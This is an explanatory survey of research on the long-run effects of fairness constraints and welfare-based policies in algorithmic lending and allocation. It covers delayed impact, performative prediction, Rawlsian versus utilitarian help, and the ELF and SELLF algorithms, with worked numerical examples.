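Being refused a loan may also raise or lower a person's score. Rateike and colleagues simulate one population in which refused applicants work to improve their scores, and another in which refusal discourages them and their scores decline. The footnote's Δ_n(x) is positive in the first population, which makes an extra loan worth less, and negative in the second, which makes it worth more. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports a similar finding from a 2020 conference paper. Fairness constraints helped only when the "leg-up" from a favourable decision outweighed a "lack of motivation" effect, and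 the same constraint could have opposite effects in different settings.

The ranking of policies can also change over time. Rateike and colleagues compared a lender that maximised profit under equal opportunity with one that maximised the population's ability to repay while not losing money itself. The second lender had the smaller gap in true positive rates for about the first 40 of 200 steps, but then became highly unfair. Comparing the lenders on equal opportunity at step 30 would therefore have led to the wrong choice.

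The models also disagree about how long a fairness rule must last. Hu and Chen call theirs a short-term intervention. In Paaßen and colleagues' model, any small gap that remained when the rule ended would start to grow again. Rateike and colleagues design policies that lead to the same long-run distribution of scores from any starting point, so the effect of a temporary change eventually fades. The 2024 version of their paper gives the example of a one-off subsidy, which moves scores for a while but does not change the equilibrium. Lending records from before, during and after a temporary programme would help to tell these models apart.

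All of this assumes that people keep applying. In Palit and colleagues' simulator, Eutopia, a group applies more often when it is wealthier and when the lender has recently approved more of its members. The simulator has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, and the men start out richer. A repaid loan adds to a borrower's wealth, and a default leaves it unchanged.

A lender penalised for unequal true positive rates soon equalised them, after which the penalty had no effect and the lender behaved much like a profit-maximiser. Men eventually filed four times as many applications as women. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at roughly 5 to 7% and then fell to 1.8%. The final wealth gap was about 1,087, compared with 1,181 under pure profit maximisation, a difference well within the variation between runs. A lender penalised for the wealth gap itself reduced it to 46.5 and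 kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit.

Equal opportunity can therefore hold among applicants while one group gradually disappears from the pool. It is unclear how fast this would happen in practice, because Palit and colleagues assumed the link between wealth and applications, and their assumption favours the group that starts out richer. Measuring the true link would require a survey or credit-bureau panel that also follows people who have given up applying, because a lender's files contain only people who applied.

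Long-run data of any kind are scarce. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, a case study of lending, explains that researchers can simulate a new policy if they know how decisions change people. Otherwise, they need causal assumptions to estimate its effects from data gathered under an old policy. Rateike and colleagues tried the second approach in 2024 on 5,278 records from a criminal-justice dataset. The records covered a single point in time, so the researchers had to simulate how people changed. They aimed for a gap in true positive rates of at most 0.01. The policy they derived from the estimated dynamics settled at a gap of 0.07, which fell to about 0.01 only after they kept updating the policy with new data during deployment.

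## Later work by the authors and in Tübingen on pursuing welfare directly

An institution can base its decisions on how they will affect people's later welfare. The outcome-based rule in the 2018 paper did this for one group's average score, but it required the lender to know how loans would change scores. The authors later studied what happens when the lender has only rough estimates of these effects, and when people change their behaviour in response to the rule.

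### Trading profit against welfare

All five authors of the 2018 paper worked on the follow-up about rough estimates, together with Daniel Björkegren and Joshua Blumenstock. In the model of Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, selecting a person brings the institution a profit p and changes welfare by w. The institution picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and selects everyone for whom

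(1 − α) · p + α · w ≥ 0.

When α is 0, this rule maximises profit. Raising α increases welfare but reduces profit, and if the institution knows p and w exactly, no other policy does better on both. Each further unit of profit given up adds less welfare than the one before.

If a default costs the lender 4 units in the earlier four-level lending example, and 100 points of credit score count as one unit of welfare, a loan to someone with a 75% chance of repaying has p = −0.25 and w = 0.19. The lender makes this loan once α reaches about 0.57. For a loan to someone with an even chance of repaying, p and w are both negative, so the lender refuses it at every α and therefore never lends past the peak of the outcome curve.

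Rolf and colleagues also prove that a lender under demographic parity acts as if it were using this formula with certain values of w. These values are zero or positive for everyone in the disadvantaged group and zero or negative for everyone in the advantaged group. When demographic parity raises group A's selection rate to 85%, the lender in effect counts loans as a benefit to people whose scores those loans lower by an average of 37.5 points.

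In practice the institution has to estimate p and w. Using estimates reduces the weighted total of profit and welfare by at most (1 − α) times the average error in p plus α times the average error in w. Errors in w therefore matter more as α rises, and welfare is usually harder to measure than profit. In one simulation, profit and welfare were positively correlated and the welfare estimates were much noisier than the profit estimates. Beyond a certain α, giving more weight to estimated welfare lowered actual welfare, because profit predicted actual welfare better than the welfare estimates did. The same could happen in lending, where profit and score change both rise with the chance of repayment.

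An experiment on harvesting abalone, a shellfish, gives an idea of how much data the method needs. The welfare measure favoured taking older animals. Models trained on only 33 animals produced a useful trade-off, but with 16, giving any weight to estimated welfare reduced actual welfare.

The researchers also applied the formula to 39,817 YouTube videos, using views as the measure of profit and an estimate of whether a video promoted a debunked conspiracy theory as the measure of quality. Starting from the policy that maximised engagement, they could raise average quality by 1.1% while losing 0.1% of engagement. At α = 0.8, raising quality by another 0.3% reduced engagement by 5.2%. These figures depend on the accuracy of the conspiracy estimate, which the researchers could check only against 541 hand-labelled videos that they had also used to train it.

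### When people invest in response to the rule

Lydia Liu wrote the other follow-up with a different group, mostly at Microsoft Research. In the 2018 model, people's scores change after the lender's decision. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, let people decide beforehand whether to become qualified, for example by studying for a degree. Qualifying costs C, which varies from person to person, and acceptance brings a reward r. A person invests if

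r · (TPR − FPR) > C,

where TPR is the true positive rate for the person's group and FPR is the share of its unqualified members whom the institution accepts. The institution then refits its rule to the new population, people respond again, and the process may settle at an equilibrium.

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the reward is 0.5. On a test marked from 0 to 1, qualified people in group 1 score above 0.5 and unqualified people below it, but in group 2 the dividing line is 0.7. The groups are the same size, and the institution gains as much from accepting a qualified person as it loses from accepting an unqualified one.

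| Cut-off | Share of group 1 that invests | Share of group 2 that invests | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both groups | 50% | 36% | Yes |
| 0.7 for both groups | 30% | 50% | Yes |
| 0.583 for both groups | 42% | 42% | No |
| 0.5 for group 1, 0.7 for group 2 | 50% | 50% | Yes |

With a cut-off of 0.5, two in seven unqualified people in group 2 pass, so members of that group gain less by qualifying. With a cut-off of 0.7, 40% of qualified people in group 1 fail, which discourages investment in that group. A cut-off of 0.583 treats the groups equally, but a small disturbance sends the system to one of the unequal outcomes. Separate cut-offs solve the problem, because each group has a rule that identifies its qualified members perfectly.

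Real scores rarely separate people who will repay from people who will default perfectly, and when they don't, separate rules can hurt. Liu, Wilson and colleagues simulated the model with Federal Reserve credit data, where the scores of people who repaid and people who defaulted overlap. Separate rules raised the final qualification rates of the white and Asian groups and lowered those of the Black and Hispanic groups, by less than three percentage points when costs were spread evenly. The effects were much larger with other distributions of costs.

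Subsidising the cost of qualifying worked better. The researchers prove that a subsidy always creates an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate, although the population may not reach it. In one simulation with separate rules, a very large subsidy to the Black group set off a cycle and lowered its average qualification rate. The case for subsidies also assumes that people can control whether they qualify, but the researchers acknowledge that a competent business owner may still default in a recession.

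### Performative prediction

Moritz Hardt joined the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen part-time in July 2021 and full-time in January 2022. He founded its Social Foundations of Computation department, which aims to treat computer science from the ground up as a social science, according to the institute's *Social perspective on computer science at the center of research*. One of the department's main subjects is performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the population they are about. Hardt had helped found this field at Berkeley.

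In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study how deploying a model can change the data later used to judge it. A model is stable if no other model has a smaller prediction error on the data that results from deploying the stable model. A model is optimal if it has the smallest error when each model is judged on the data that would result from deploying it.

*Performative Prediction* opens with the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. Suppose all applicants are alike, and their actual risk is 10% plus half of the bank's prediction. If the bank predicts 10%, then 15% default. It retrains on that data and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The predictions settle at 20%, where they match the actual default rate and retraining no longer changes them.

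Yet if the bank predicted zero risk and charged accordingly, only 10% of borrowers would default. Its average squared error would be 0.10, compared with 0.16 at the stable point. Retraining would never lead the bank to predict zero, because that prediction has an error of 0.20 on the data it already has. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish "learning", which means fitting the current population, from "steering", which means moving the population to where prediction is easier. In the example, the bank can improve on the stable point only by steering. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) suggests that a bank could also avoid getting stuck at the stable point by predicting risk separately for each interest rate.

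Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe delayed impact as "an instance of performative prediction". The performative prediction framework adds retraining to the one-step model, in which the lender knows the chance of repayment at each score and never has to re-estimate it. The framework also allows that chance to change. But in its basic version, the data depend only on the currently deployed model, whereas in repeated lending each round starts from the scores left by the previous round.

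The basic framework also leaves out group welfare, because it measures only a model's prediction error. Steering happens to help borrowers in the example, but a population with a 90% default rate is as easy to predict as one with a 10% rate. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. An institution that cares about a group's welfare has to add it as a separate goal.

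### Helping the neediest first

Welfare is the only goal in *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (2025), which Hardt wrote with Jiduan Wu, Rediet Abebe and Ana-Andreea Stoica. A planner looks after N people and can help M of them at each step. A person with welfare U gains f(U) on average if helped and loses g(U) if not, through events such as illness or unemployment. The immediate effect of helping someone is therefore f(U) + g(U), the gain plus the avoided loss.

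The paper compares two families of policies. A Rawlsian policy, named after the philosopher John Rawls, helps the people with the lowest welfare. A utilitarian policy helps those for whom the immediate effect is largest. Both have versions for planners who know less. For example, a utilitarian planner who can observe only welfare levels helps the people who are best off.

Wu and colleagues prove that the Rawlsian policy produces at least as much average welfare growth in the long run under these main conditions:

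- Better-off people gain at least as much from help as worse-off people, and lose no more without it.
- The upper and lower limits of f and g are the same for everyone.
- The budget is large enough to keep everybody's welfare from falling below zero, which the paper calls the survival condition. With common limits, this means M · f_min > (N − M) · g_max.

Suppose the planner can help two people out of ten. Help is worth 5 to the worst off and 8 to the best off, and going without costs the worst off 1 and the best off 0.25. The survival condition holds, since 2 × 5 is more than 8 × 1. The long-run growth in average welfare per step is then

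Rawlsian: 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.4

Utilitarian: 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

At first the utilitarian policy does better, because helping one of the best-off people has an effect of 8.25, compared with 6 for one of the worst off. But it keeps helping the same two people forever, while the other eight decline and lose 1 each at every step. The Rawlsian policy gradually lifts everyone to a level where getting help adds 8 and going without it subtracts only 0.25.

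Choosing recipients at random leads to the same long-run growth of 1.4, so the advantage comes from spreading help around and doesn't require the planner to identify the neediest correctly. The advantage also depends on g. If everyone lost the same amount without help, the two policies would tie, and if the better off lost more, the utilitarian policy would win. The utilitarian policy also wins when the budget is too small for any policy to keep everyone above zero.

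For the simulations, the researchers took starting incomes from a US Census Bureau survey and reduced 39,720 records to 206 simulated people, one of whom received help at each step. The utilitarian policies led for the first few hundred steps, then the Rawlsian policies overtook them and stayed ahead until the run ended at step 6,000. If each step were a month, the Rawlsian policies would take more than 20 years to pull ahead. The Rawlsian policy usually still won when the limits of f and g differed moderately between people. Only the starting incomes came from data, and the researchers chose f and g themselves. In the theory, a neglected person's welfare can also fall without limit, which a minimum income or family support would prevent in real life.

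The paper cites *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* once, in its review of related work, as a study of the long-term effects of fair algorithms. Like the 2018 paper, it examines whether a policy that looks good now leads to better lives later, but its model comes from a 1975 paper by Roy Radner and Michael Rothschild on how a manager should divide effort between projects. The model has no lender, profit or protected groups.

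In this model, help always raises a person's expected welfare, whereas a loan can lower a borrower's score. The result so supports giving cash or training to the poorest, but not loans they are unlikely to repay. Wu and colleagues mention Austria, which in 2020 began predicting jobseekers' chances of finding work and offering the most support to those with middling chances. Their theorem suggests judging such a scheme over a much longer period than its first few years.

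### Enforcing a target for later outcomes

The main objection to pursuing welfare directly is that an institution has to know how its decisions change people's lives, and usually it doesn't. Weber and colleagues designed an algorithm called ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness) that uses past records in place of an outcome model. For each past applicant, the records must include the earlier model's prediction and a later outcome, such as the person's savings rate two years on. The user sets a minimum for a group's average outcome and a limit, such as 5%, on the probability that ELF returns a model that misses it. If the data are too weak to guarantee this, ELF returns "No Solution Found".

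ELF estimates the effect of a new model by reweighting the old outcomes. Suppose the old model approved 20% of a certain type of applicant, and the savings rate later rose by an average of 4 points among those approved and fell by an average of 1 point among those refused. A new model would approve 60%. Each approved applicant in the records counts three times (0.6 / 0.2) and each refused applicant counts as half (0.4 / 0.8), which gives an estimated average rise of 2 points.

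This works only if the old model sometimes made each decision the new one might make. A lender with a strict cut-off has no loan outcomes for applicants below it, so ELF could not evaluate a lower cut-off from that lender's records. The guarantee also assumes that decisions still affect people as they did when the lender collected the data, which is doubtful if the outcome takes years to appear.

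A lender's records also lack repayment outcomes for the people it refused. If it calculates true positive rates only among people it approved, both groups' rates will be 100%, however unfair its policy is. SELLF, the algorithm in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, predicts the missing outcomes and limits the error these predictions can introduce. For example, the gap between two groups' shares of qualified people stays below 5 percentage points if the calculated gap and the bias from the predictions are both below 2.5 points.

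In a lending simulation, SELLF reduced the average gap in true positive rates to 3 percentage points, compared with 38 for a profit-maximising algorithm. Both started with funds of 1,000, and the profit-maximising algorithm finished with about 1,625 and SELLF with 1,246. SELLF did less well at changing people's outcomes. In a school admissions simulation, the gap in the share of students able to pass an exam was 12 points under SELLF and 15 under the profit-maximising algorithm, and no algorithm reached the target of 5.

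SELLF doesn't need a model of how decisions change people, but it learns by making decisions, and it made 500,000 in these experiments. Its guarantee also requires that every type of person it refuses had some chance of approval earlier. A real lender would have to make many risky loans to learn this way, and the researchers acknowledge that such learning may be infeasible where the stakes are high.

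Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, return to the 2018 model to study how much profit a lender loses by meeting an outcome target, which is a limit on the gap between the two groups' average scores. The price of fairness is the largest share of the lender's maximum profit that meeting the target can cost. Over a single round, this share can approach 100% as the permitted gap shrinks to zero, even if the groups start with almost identical scores.

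Over many rounds, a lender can approve everyone whose score it expects to rise without giving up any profit. In the four-level example, this includes people with a 75% chance of repaying, on whom the lender loses an average of 0.25 units on the first loan. Suppose each repayment moves a borrower up one level and the lender stops after a default. The second loan then adds 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 units on average and the third adds 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.48, so the lender is ahead by the third round. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap and earned more than a lender that maximised profit in each round.

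To follow the policy, the lender must know at which scores a loan helps on average, as the outcome-based rule also required in 2018. The proof that the price falls to zero also assumes that the lender sees the results of several loans before a borrower's score changes. The policy never lends to people whose scores a loan is expected to lower, who make up 60% of group A in the example. The theorem therefore applies only if the permitted gap is at least as large as the average score of these people in either group.
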